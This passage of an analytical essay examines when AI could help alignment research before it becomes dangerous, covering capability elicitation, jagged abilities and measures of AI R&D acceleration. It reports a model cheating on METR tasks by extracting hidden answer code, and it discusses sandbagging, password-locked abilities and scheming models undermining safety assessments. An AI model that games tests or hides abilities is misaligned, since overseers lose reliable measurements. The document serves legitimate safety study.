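| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The gain in software was small partly because the usual limit was already high. The benefit of more computing time can also depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points without it.

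Computing time strongly affects how well models can carry out cyberattacks, one of the main routes to the upper edge. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, giving the leading models 20 times as many tokens raised the length of cyber tasks they could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14. In one simulated attack on a network, no model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI had already found in March 2026 that newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones, so tests with a fixed limit may underestimate ability more with each generation.

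### Further training

A developer can also train a finished model further on a particular task. Davidson and colleagues found that this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, which makes it affordable for many people who could not build a leading model. They need either the model's weights or a company that will train it for them.

Researchers can test how well elicitation works by building models whose abilities they already know. *The Elicitation Game* tests which methods recover an ability that models were trained to hide until someone supplied a password. The paper also notes that people have sometimes drawn out unsuspected abilities long after a model's release. Anyone who has the weights can keep trying for years after the developer has run out of time for testing.

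### What a developer gets and what anyone could get

The lower edge depends on what a developer's own staff can reliably get from the model in real alignment research, on problems without known answers. The upper edge depends on the most the model could do, because one success may be enough to cause a catastrophe. For misuse, that means what the most skilled person who might gain access could get it to do, and for loss of control, what the model might do on its own at its best.

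If an AI succeeds at a task in 10% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is about 88%. An attacker trying to break into a computer can see which attempt worked, so the attacker's chance of success is also about 88%. A researcher with 20 proposed answers to an alignment question, and no way to tell which are right, still has only a 10% chance of picking a correct one.

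McFadyen and colleagues found a smaller version of this difference. They normally counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks, because a model can find the right answer and then abandon it.

The difference between what the developer reliably gets from a model and the worst case can shrink the band considerably. Suppose a model becomes useful for alignment research at an ability of 20 and dangerous at 100. If everyone got exactly the ability that the test measures, the band would run from scores of 20 to 100. Suppose instead that the developer reliably gets 0.8*s* from a model with a score of *s*, while the worst case is 3*s*. The model is then useful only if *s* is at least 25 (0.8*s* ≥ 20), and it stays below the danger level only if *s* is less than about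 33 (3*s* < 100). The band now runs from 25 to about 33, about a tenth of its former width.

| What the developer gets | Worst case | Useful from a score of | Dangerous from a score of | Safe range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | *s* | 20 | 100 | 20 to 100 |
| 0.8*s* | 3*s* | 25 | 33 | 25 to 33 |
| 0.5*s* | 3*s* | 40 | 33 | None |
| 0.8*s* | 5*s* | 25 | 20 | None |
| 1.2*s* | 4.5*s* | 17 | 22 | 17 to 22 |

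With these edges, the range disappears once the worst case is more than five times what the developer gets. This can happen because outsiders do better than expected or because the developer does worse.

The last row shows what happens if someone publishes a scaffold that lets everyone get 50% more out of every model. Compared with the second row, both edges move to weaker models, so AI becomes both useful and dangerous sooner, and the range is no wider in proportion. To widen it, the developer has to get more alignment research out of its models without giving the same help to attackers or to a misaligned model.

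The factor of 3 is invented but not extreme, since two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. This doesn't mean they tripled its ability, because a score of 40% doesn't necessarily represent twice as much ability as a score of 20%.

### Why alignment skill may stay hidden

The factor of 0.8 could be far too high. Carlsmith gives several reasons why people might fail to get expert-level alignment research from a model capable of it.

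One obstacle to eliciting alignment research from AI is that the field has few examples to train on and few experts to give feedback. Carlsmith thinks people may find a way around this shortage but concedes that it could be a more fundamental barrier.

Developers may also put too little effort into making models useful for alignment research. Someone has to build the right scaffold and interface and fix the problems that arise when the model trains on a new kind of task. Carlsmith calls this tedious work "schlep" and offers no solution except doing it. Making a model a better programmer has a much more obvious commercial reward, so developers may do that first.

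The reason he examines most closely is poor evaluation, which makes good research harder to elicit as well as to check. People who can't tell good alignment research from bad can't train a model to produce the good kind, or notice which prompts and tools improve its work. Their training may instead teach it to agree with their existing opinions. They could then fail to get its best research even if it isn't deliberately underperforming. Deliberate underperformance is another possible reason.

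Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for drawing out good answers on tasks that people can't supervise, including training on easier tasks in the hope that the skill carries over. None worked reliably under all three of the realistic difficulties in their tests. Developers can't yet count on these methods to make up for poor evaluation.

Weak evaluation also affects the two edges unequally. AISI finds that extra computing time seems to help most where an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes, as in coding, mathematics and hacking. An agent can check whether an attack worked, but it may never be able to check whether its argument about a future model's motives was right. Better elicitation could therefore raise the worst case faster than it improves conceptual alignment research. Empirical alignment research is more like coding, so it should benefit too.

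Carlsmith is less pessimistic than this may suggest. He finds current models decent at philosophy and useful for thinking through conceptual questions. He also sees some reasons why conceptual research might be easier to automate, since it doesn't require waiting for experiments to finish.

### When testing can limit the risk

Developers never observe the worst case directly, so they have to estimate it. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Redwood Research, 2025), Josh Clymer explains when this can work. Developers replace each possible source of danger with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, then measure what the stand-in achieves.

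For misuse, a red team stands in for real attackers and tries to get dangerous results from the model. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who are more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to be using the model. If such a team fails, lone terrorists will probably fail too. But a team good enough to represent lone terrorists may be too weak to represent a government's hackers. AISI points out that attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power.

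This reasoning applies only to a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. No red team can match the efforts of everyone who might invent a better scaffold over the next few years. Clymer proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the tests as methods improve. When a test shows a dangerous increase, the developer can respond if the model has stayed on its secure servers, but not if it has published the weights.

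Finding a stand-in for the model itself is harder. The developer can use a version that doesn't refuse requests, or train the model to do the dangerous task as well as possible. This training works only if people can demonstrate or recognise better performance, and an agent may do best with strategies that no person would choose. In one set of research tasks, for instance, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so an agent that learned to imitate the experts might have done worse than it could. Clymer calls the effectiveness of elicitation a "messy empirical question".

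### Safety margins and the objection that they close the band

A test shows only the abilities that testers managed to elicit, so developers need to allow for greater ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as lower bounds on ability and warns that nobody can be certain how far above them protections must extend. Davidson and colleagues had suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a level of ability below the one developers consider hazardous.

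The idea has since entered guidance for developers. METR (2025) published a sample company safety framework that calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and appropriate safety margins. The framework is based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and METR doesn't present it as its own recommendation. The word "appropriate" leaves the size of the margin open, and in the worked example that size determines whether any useful model passes.

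AISI's current practice gives developers one way to judge how large the margin should be. AISI tests models at several budgets and looks for the point where more computing time stops adding successes. If a model's results are still rising when the test ends, the score understates what the model can do, and the margin should be larger. If the results have levelled off, a smaller margin may be enough, though McFadyen and colleagues caution that a different scaffold could make them rise again.

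One objection to margins is that a cautious developer can always imagine a worse case. If the developer can't rule out that someone will get five times the measured ability from a model, the safe range in the example is empty, and the developer may have to give up models that could have made later AI safer. It could also decide that margins are unworkable and ignore them.

One reply is that a margin doesn't need to cover every conceivable case. A contributor to *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* thinks that tests can't guarantee what a model will do under future elicitation but can support a forecast with a range. The developer could then act on, for example, the upper end of a 95% range. Suppose testers think the worst case is probably about 1.8 times the measured score, are 95% sure it is below 3 times, and can't exclude 10 times. A margin that covered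 10 times would rule out every useful model, while a margin of 3 times would leave scores from 25 to 33.

Whether 95% is enough depends on *r*, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe. At the top of the range there is a 5% chance that the model can exceed the danger level. If one in ten such models led to a catastrophe within a year, the risk from this error would be 0.5%, which is acceptable if *r* is 1% but not if it is 0.1%.

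The forecast also needs evidence. A contributor to *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the amount of hidden ability has stayed the same or fallen since GPT-4, because companies now train their models more thoroughly on tasks they can score, but accepts that models may still have hidden ability on messier tasks. Testers could roughly bound that ability by assuming that better elicitation would make a model as good at messy tasks as it already is at the tasks it trained on. This assumption is a best guess, but it would replace an unlimited worst case with one that testers can estimate.

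Repeated testing can shrink the margin further. Suppose the red team gets as much from a model today as any outsider can, and new methods raise what outsiders can get by 5% a month. At that rate, it would triple in almost two years but rise only about 16% in three months. A developer that keeps the model secure and tests it every three months could allow for 1.16 times the measured ability instead of 3 times, and the safe range would run from 25 to 86. A developer that publishes the weights would still need the larger margin.

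The calculation assumes that elicitation improves steadily, but it doesn't always. The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score took effect immediately. A developer that uses a small margin therefore has to be able to restrict the model as soon as someone finds a much better elicitation method, without waiting for the next scheduled test.

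## Why uneven abilities turn the band into a region

A safe band of test scores, such as 25 to 33, makes sense only if one score measures both how useful and how dangerous a model is. But a model may be very good at hacking and poor at planning experiments. A developer then has to consider several abilities at once, and the band becomes a region of all the combinations of abilities that make a model useful enough without making it too dangerous.

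### The jagged frontier

The usual name for this unevenness, the "jagged frontier", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which some of 758 management consultants had GPT-4 and others had no AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that on 18 tasks connected with launching a new product, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. They also set a business problem, designed so that AI would get it wrong, that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer, compared with 60% and 71% in the two groups that had it.

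A system has a jagged profile if it is much better at some tasks than at others that people find about as hard. For example, people would have struggled to guess which tasks GPT-4 could do, because the tasks seemed about equally difficult.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but AI's abilities are still uneven. Ethan Mollick, one of the experiment's authors, wrote in *The Shape of AI* in December 2025 that AI had become really good at very hard maths, which had recently been beyond it, but was still bad at running a vending machine. He argues that a single weakness at a critical step can stop AI from automating a whole workflow.

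In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave several reasons why this unevenness may last. Developers can train a model intensively on maths and code because they can check the answers, but they have no such check for business strategy. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a prompt, but an office worker can't do the same with knowledge built up over years, such as whom to call when the accounting system fails. Some jobs need hands-on experience, and in others an adversary is trying to make the AI fail.

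By these standards, building and running an experiment is much better suited to automation than making an overall safety assessment, which a scheming model would have a reason to undermine.

Toner wants people to pay more attention to the order in which AI's abilities arrive. She says that if AI improved evenly, it might make sense to wait for better models before trying hard to automate alignment research. But if it improves unevenly, she says people should try hard now, so that alignment research becomes one of AI's strengths.

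### A model as a list of abilities

Suppose a developer scores its models from 0 to 100 in coding, experiment design, research judgement, cyberattack and biology. The elicitation, the deployment context and the people checking the work stay the same. A model speeds up alignment research enough only if it scores at least 60 in coding, design and judgement, and its risk is unmanageable if it scores 80 or more in either cyberattack or biology. A model is then in the region if

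min(coding, design, judgement) ≥ 60 and max(cyberattack, biology) < 80.

An AI model's weakest research ability determines whether it is useful for alignment research, and its strongest dangerous ability determines whether its risk is manageable. The three models below are hypothetical.

| Model | Coding | Design | Judgement | Cyberattack | Biology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 50 | In the region |
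| Y | 85 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 55 | Dangerous before it is useful |
| Z | 90 | 75 | 35 | 65 | 55 | Manageable, but useful only in part |

All three models average 64, so an index based on the average would rate them equally. But the developer would have to lock down Y to prevent cyberattacks, and would get little alignment research in return. Z can design and run experiments but can't tell which results matter, so it can help a team whose members can make that judgement. A rating for one ability wouldn't capture most of these differences. For example, a model with any level of research judgement could get the Critical cyber rating that OpenAI gave Astra.

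A model needs several abilities to be useful but only one to be dangerous, which makes usefulness harder to reach and danger easier. Suppose each of the five abilities has a 50% chance of passing its threshold in the next model, independently of the others. The model has a 12.5% chance of being useful and a 75% chance of being dangerous. The chance that it is useful without being dangerous is only about 3%.

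*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish a list like this for each model. It converts each score into the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and caps that number so that one vastly superhuman ability doesn't outweigh the rest. In the paper's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a maths contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles.

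Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also define a "jaggedness index", the standard deviation of a model's converted scores. It fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, because the newer model was much better at the puzzles and only slightly better at maths. This comparison illustrates the method, but it uses only two tasks, which is too few to show that AI is becoming less jagged.

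A developer can't use the index to determine whether a model is in the region. The same calculation on the scores in the table gives a spread of about 20 points for Y and 19 for Z, although only Y is too dangerous. Overall safety scores have a similar limitation. *DeepSight* (2026) compared 14 models on nine kinds of severe risk and found that a model with one of the best overall scores could still have a critical weakness in one kind. No model came first in more than two of the nine.

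### When danger needs several abilities

The rule that any one ability can make a model dangerous may be too pessimistic. Morris and colleagues argue that complex catastrophic acts rarely depend on a single narrow skill. Planning a biological attack, for instance, takes reasoning and coding as well as knowledge of biology. They also suggest that a system with very uneven abilities may be less likely to escape human control, because it still needs people to do what it can't.

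This is a good argument about loss of control but a weaker one about misuse, because an attacker can supply the abilities that the model lacks. A skilled criminal group may need AI for only one difficult step. An alignment team can fill gaps in the same way by supplying the judgement that Z lacks. It therefore matters a great deal who can use a jagged model. If only the alignment team can, attackers can't combine the model's abilities with their own.

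A weakness can also make a model more dangerous. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey describes an AI that is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging whether the person asking means harm. Morris and colleagues worry about a system with superhuman technical skill but too little common sense to foresee the consequences of its actions. Better judgement might therefore make Y safer in some respects as well as more useful, so P does not necessarily rise with every ability.

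### Unlucky orderings

Even if AI eventually becomes good at everything, its abilities may arrive in an order that defeats the plan to automate alignment research. Cotra described such "unlucky orderings" to 80,000 Hours. In her most extreme case, AIs are very good at AI research and at nothing else, not even the safety research that most resembles it. They might only be able to help the next models learn from less data. A company could then know for six months or a year that superintelligence was coming but have no AI that could help it prepare.

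Wiblin objected that an AI this narrow doesn't sound very troubling, since it couldn't take over or invent other technologies. Cotra replied that the danger would come from what it built. She compared it to AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold very well but has no broad awareness of the world. A system like that might search almost blindly through training methods until it found one that produced a general AI, which could then improve very quickly. So an estimate of P for the narrow AI has to include the models it helps to build, because a developer that tested only what the AI could do by itself would conclude that it was harmless.

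AI may also become able to cause harm before it can help prevent that harm. Wiblin imagined a specialised model that was extremely good at designing viruses. Researchers already use AI to design viruses for medical purposes. If such a model arrived before any model knew enough about medicine and society to work out countermeasures, people would need another defence. Cotra agreed, and said that AI doing defensive work was a prediction to plan around but wasn't guaranteed.

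Even an AI that could devise a countermeasure might not be able to deliver it. Wiblin's example was an AI that tells people to make ten billion of some protective device but can't help run the factories. An attacker may need to make only a small amount of a virus, whereas defenders have to protect everyone.

The AIs in Cotra's extreme case are too narrow to fill the gaps in other AIs' skills by themselves, which is what she hopes AIs will do in crunch time. But if they could find a way for models to learn from less data, people might use it to train an AI for alignment research, where examples are scarce.

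### What alignment research shares with other AI research

Cotra's extreme case seems unlikely, because much alignment research closely resembles other AI research. Leike pointed out in 2022 that empirical alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same kinds of work as other machine-learning researchers. An AI that companies train to write code and run experiments should therefore be able to do the same for alignment. Cotra's friends who already get big speed-ups from AI are safety researchers working on problems such as alignment and control.

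The resemblance also means that AI will probably automate both kinds of research at about the same time. Leike considered this one of the main drawbacks of his plan. He wrote that by the time an AI could contribute much to alignment, it might already be automating machine-learning research in general.

AI could even speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Suppose empirical work takes up 80% of an alignment group's time and 95% of a capabilities group's, and conceptual work takes up the rest. If AI does all the empirical work almost instantly, the alignment group works 5 times as fast and the capabilities group 20 times as fast. The AI would easily count as useful if k were 2, but not if being useful required alignment research to keep pace with capabilities research. In practice, both groups would also need computing power for their experiments, which could make both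 speed-ups much smaller.

Morris and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that engineering is a major bottleneck in machine-learning research, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. If so, a model that was excellent at coding but had few good ideas of its own could greatly speed up AI development, but it would do less for the parts of alignment research that need new ideas.

Leike thought companies would very probably automate machine-learning research anyway, as soon as their models were good enough. If so, building an alignment MVP would make little difference to the overall speed of AI progress. This answers the objection that his plan would make things worse, but alignment research could still fall behind.

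The alignment theorist Abram Demski thought in 2024 that something like this was already happening. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, he reported that chatbots often wrote bad code but eventually got it working if he kept pointing out the problems. When he asked them about his own field, a mathematical and philosophical kind of alignment theory, he got "garbage". The models tended to agree with him enthusiastically and repeat his points. He had not run systematic experiments, and most of his experience was with models older than Claude 3.

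Demski's verdict no longer fits AI's help with alignment research in general. Agents can now carry out whole experiments, and Carlsmith finds current models decent at philosophy. But the unevenness Demski noticed remains. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, for instance, managed the engineering but not the open-ended research. In a late 2025 interview, Cotra said AI was much less helpful with her own work, such as unusual conceptual questions and grant decisions, than with her friends' machine-learning research. She expects AI to do worse the further a task is from machine learning and software engineering. None of this directly tests AI on the kind of theory Demski works on, where good work is also hardest to recognise.

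Demski suspected that a shortage of training data was part of the problem. Others offered a more worrying explanation, that an AI able to do alignment theory would already have killed everyone. He answered that they would have said the same about programming a few years earlier. He thought developers could make models more useful for safety research without making them much more capable in other ways, for instance by pairing safety researchers with engineers who would build tools for them. In the table's terms, this would mean raising Z's judgement while leaving its cyberattack score almost unchanged.

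### The case for a single scale

If a model's abilities usually rise together, models like Y and Z will be rare, and a single number may be enough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has made this case with benchmark scores. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one score, on the assumption that a model's results depend mainly on its general capability and the difficulty of each benchmark.

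Epoch AI found that benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks of different kinds, such as maths and coding (0.68), as for benchmarks of the same kind (0.79).

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also looked for the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. In other analyses, one common factor accounted for more of the variation, with almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models.

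A single number can also predict a model's results on new kinds of test. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed the scores of 96 model versions on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. The average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variation in its score on one of these four. Using three numbers per model raised this only to 81%, and the single number did better with some statistical methods.

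This is strong evidence that a general index is a good first guess, but weaker evidence that it can locate the edges of the band.

**Models that are close in ability can still differ.** If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.73 will disagree about which of two models is better roughly a quarter of the time. Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones, since, as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the common factor. Most abilities will probably improve together in the long run, but a developer trying to use a band that lasts a year needs to know which abilities will arrive first within that year.

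**The common factor may be getting weaker.** Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when companies began to build models that reason at length. The later group had only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

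**Abilities can rise together and still reach their thresholds in the wrong order.** Suppose each of a developer's models scores exactly 30 points higher in cyberattack than in research judgement. The two abilities are perfectly correlated, so one number describes each model. But when judgement reaches its threshold of 60, cyberattack is already at 90, past its limit of 80. A common factor would justify putting the two edges on one scale, but it wouldn't show which comes first.

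**Benchmarks leave out much of what alignment research needs.** The ones that count most in Epoch's analysis test areas such as maths, coding, scientific knowledge and games. None tests whether a model can tell a good alignment strategy from a bad one. To find out whether a new benchmark measures something distinct, Zhu suggests checking how well a model's other scores predict its score on the new one, and whether the benchmark still differs from the others once the effect of release date is removed. A benchmark of research judgement could go through the same checks, but someone would first have to decide which answers were right.

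It also matters why abilities rise together. Epoch AI describes a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves performance at everything, and a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation. Epoch found a hint of the contingent explanation in a smaller pattern it calls "Claudiness". Claude models were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced maths, as one might expect if Anthropic had concentrated on agents. The pattern was only borderline significant.

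If the deep explanation is right, a developer can't make a model much better at alignment research without also making it better at hacking. Its models will then fall along a single line, and a band with two edges will describe them roughly correctly. If the contingent explanation is right, the developer has more choice about which abilities to improve, and could aim for a model like X instead of one like Y. But it would have to train for alignment research separately, because making a model a better programmer wouldn't also make it better at alignment research.

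## How to tell when AI enters or leaves the band

If a model can get better at programming without getting better at alignment research, a developer needs separate indicators for the two. Most current indicators cover software and AI research in general. They give some warning of the upper limit, because faster AI research brings dangerous models sooner, but they are weak evidence of whether AI has reached the lower limit.

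### Why benchmark scores settle little

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that benchmark results are the easiest evidence to collect and the least informative. Scores on a new benchmark climb until they approach the maximum, and then researchers build a harder one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that scores now reach that point within months on tests meant to challenge AI for years. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether an AI can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and was near the maximum score fifteen months later.

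Cotra said that perfect scores on every benchmark then in use would not convince her that an AI could take over the world. She therefore doubted that benchmarks alone would lead anyone to raise the alarm. She put more trust in observed productivity, meaning whether a company is making discoveries faster than it used to, and called it "a very late but also very clear signal". It comes late because it appears only after AI has begun to speed up research.

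### METR's time horizons

A time horizon is meant to measure ability on a scale with no maximum. METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks that take skilled people from a few minutes to a whole day, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A stronger model gets a longer horizon instead of a score closer to 100%.

The time-horizon scale has no maximum, but the length of the available tasks limits what can be measured. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks to test the model on.

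METR (2026) got very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it counted the model's cheating attempts. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
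| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A few long tasks can produce differences this large. Suppose a model gets ten tasks of about 20 hours each, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those four tasks are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same results therefore put its horizon below, at or above 20 hours, depending on how cheating is counted.

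Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR considers none of the three values robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

Time horizons are an early sign that AI is nearing either edge of the band, since the same software skills help with experiments and with cyberattacks. But the tasks used to measure horizons have clear criteria for success, so a long horizon doesn't show that a model can choose a good research question. A 50% success rate is also far too low for work such as checking whether the next model is safe.

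### Measuring how much faster people work

A controlled trial compares people's speed with and without AI, so it comes closer to measuring a speed-up. Cotra described METR's trial to 80,000 Hours as the first of its kind, or at least the largest and best. In that trial, AI slowed software developers down as they worked through items on their to-do lists. Cotra didn't expect the slowdown to last, and the models in the trial are now old.

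Such trials may also become harder to run. Developers who rely on AI may refuse to take part if they might have to work without it. The volunteers would then be the people AI helps least, and the measured speed-up would be smaller than the real one.

Cotra suggests that companies run trials of new internal tools by giving them to some teams before others. A company could do this with its alignment teams, though it may have too few for a precise answer. Suppose ten teams get the tool early and ten get it late, and a team's output typically differs from the average by 50%. The difference between the two groups then has a standard error of about 22% of average output, so the trial could detect a doubling of output but not a 20% gain.

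Companies can survey their staff much more quickly. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers.

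Even an accurate answer about individual work would not show how much AI speeds up the whole company. If AI made 52% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company's work as a whole would go only about 1.9 times as fast. Surveys can also understate what AI can do. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and for overlooking the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

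### Code that AI both writes and reviews

AI companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes. Cotra would rather know the share of code changes that AI mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. She thinks this would indicate how capable the AI is and how much authority people have given it. If people have to approve every change, the time they take limits how fast research can go. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

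Separate figures for writing and reviewing aren't enough to work out Cotra's measure. Suppose AI writes 80% of a company's changes and reviews 30% of all changes without a human reviewer. The share that AI both writes and reviews alone could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, depending on how much of the AI's code people review.

A rising share of unreviewed AI changes could raise both S, the speed-up of alignment research, and P, the chance of catastrophe. The share alone doesn't show whether people stopped reviewing because the AI had earned their trust or because they were short of time. A corrected typo also counts the same as a change to the training code.

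The volume of code is a still weaker sign. Much more code need not mean equally faster research, as METR's Thomas Kwa and people commenting on his post explain. Kwa was giving a personal view, which some of his colleagues dispute. Suppose coding takes half of a team's time and every result needs a fixed amount of code and other work. Instant coding could then at most double both the results and the code. If the team produces far more code than that, it must be using code differently, perhaps to test more ideas while finding good ones only about as often as before.

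### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude investigated how people and AI did the work, and a separate Claude model rated the work on Epoch AI's scale.

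The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that over 90% was at AL3 or above, with none at AL5.

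The rise to 26% may exaggerate how much Claude improved. If a quarter of the tasks were just below AL4 in February, a small improvement could have raised them all to AL4 by August. Claude also supplied the ratings and may judge its own work too generously. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic believes other developers could produce the same index and have third parties validate it.

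The 26% share also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If it referred to working time and AI did that part instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the work where Claude collaborates. The index covers AI research in general, and Claude's share of alignment research could be higher or lower.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI also reported on automating its research in early September, in a post titled *Research acceleration*, which Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, so such an intern falls well short of an alignment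 MVP.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to step in on over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That share excludes failed tasks. For example, if agents attempted 100 tasks and completed 60, 33 of them with human help, they completed only 27 of the 100 by themselves.

How often people step in is a useful sign of whether AI has reached the lower edge of the band, because interventions take up the human time that AI is supposed to save. But a brief hint and two hours of help each count as one intervention, and the rate would also fall if people paid less attention.

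### Anthropic's twofold yardstick

The clearest attempt to measure observed productivity is in Anthropic's safety policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The company judges this by whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

METR investigated AI R&D acceleration from inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. The main public evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3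 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times its old level for AI alone to double it.

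By this arithmetic Anthropic was just short of the threshold, but METR's range for the total, 1.3 to 3, puts AI's contribution anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the threshold had probably been passed, according to thezvi's commentary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The result also depends on the baseline. METR says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% higher than the one METR used, the 1.9 falls to about 1.6. But AI was already helping researchers during the baseline period, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure. The index could also exaggerate progress because it consists of tasks that are easy to check.

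This indicator is a late sign that AI has reached the upper edge of the band. It measures how fast the models are improving, so the reading could be two while the models are still manageable. It doesn't measure S directly, though a doubled pace of capabilities research would be a reason to set k, the speed-up that counts as useful, at 2 or more.

### Whether the acceleration will feed itself

If the pace of research doubles, that could be a one-off gain or the start of continuing acceleration. It depends on whether each generation of AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of the next improvement.

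Suppose each generation of AI makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, and the first improvement takes 12 months. If every further improvement needs 1.2 times as much work as the last, the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months. If each needs 1.8 times as much work, they take 14.4 and 17.3 months. AI speeds up research equally in both cases, but progress slows in the second because the work required grows faster than the speed of research.

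METR saw no strong diminishing returns or major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the following 12 months. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. A better test would follow several generations of models and compare how much each sped up research with how much harder the next improvement was to make.

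### Signs that control is weakening

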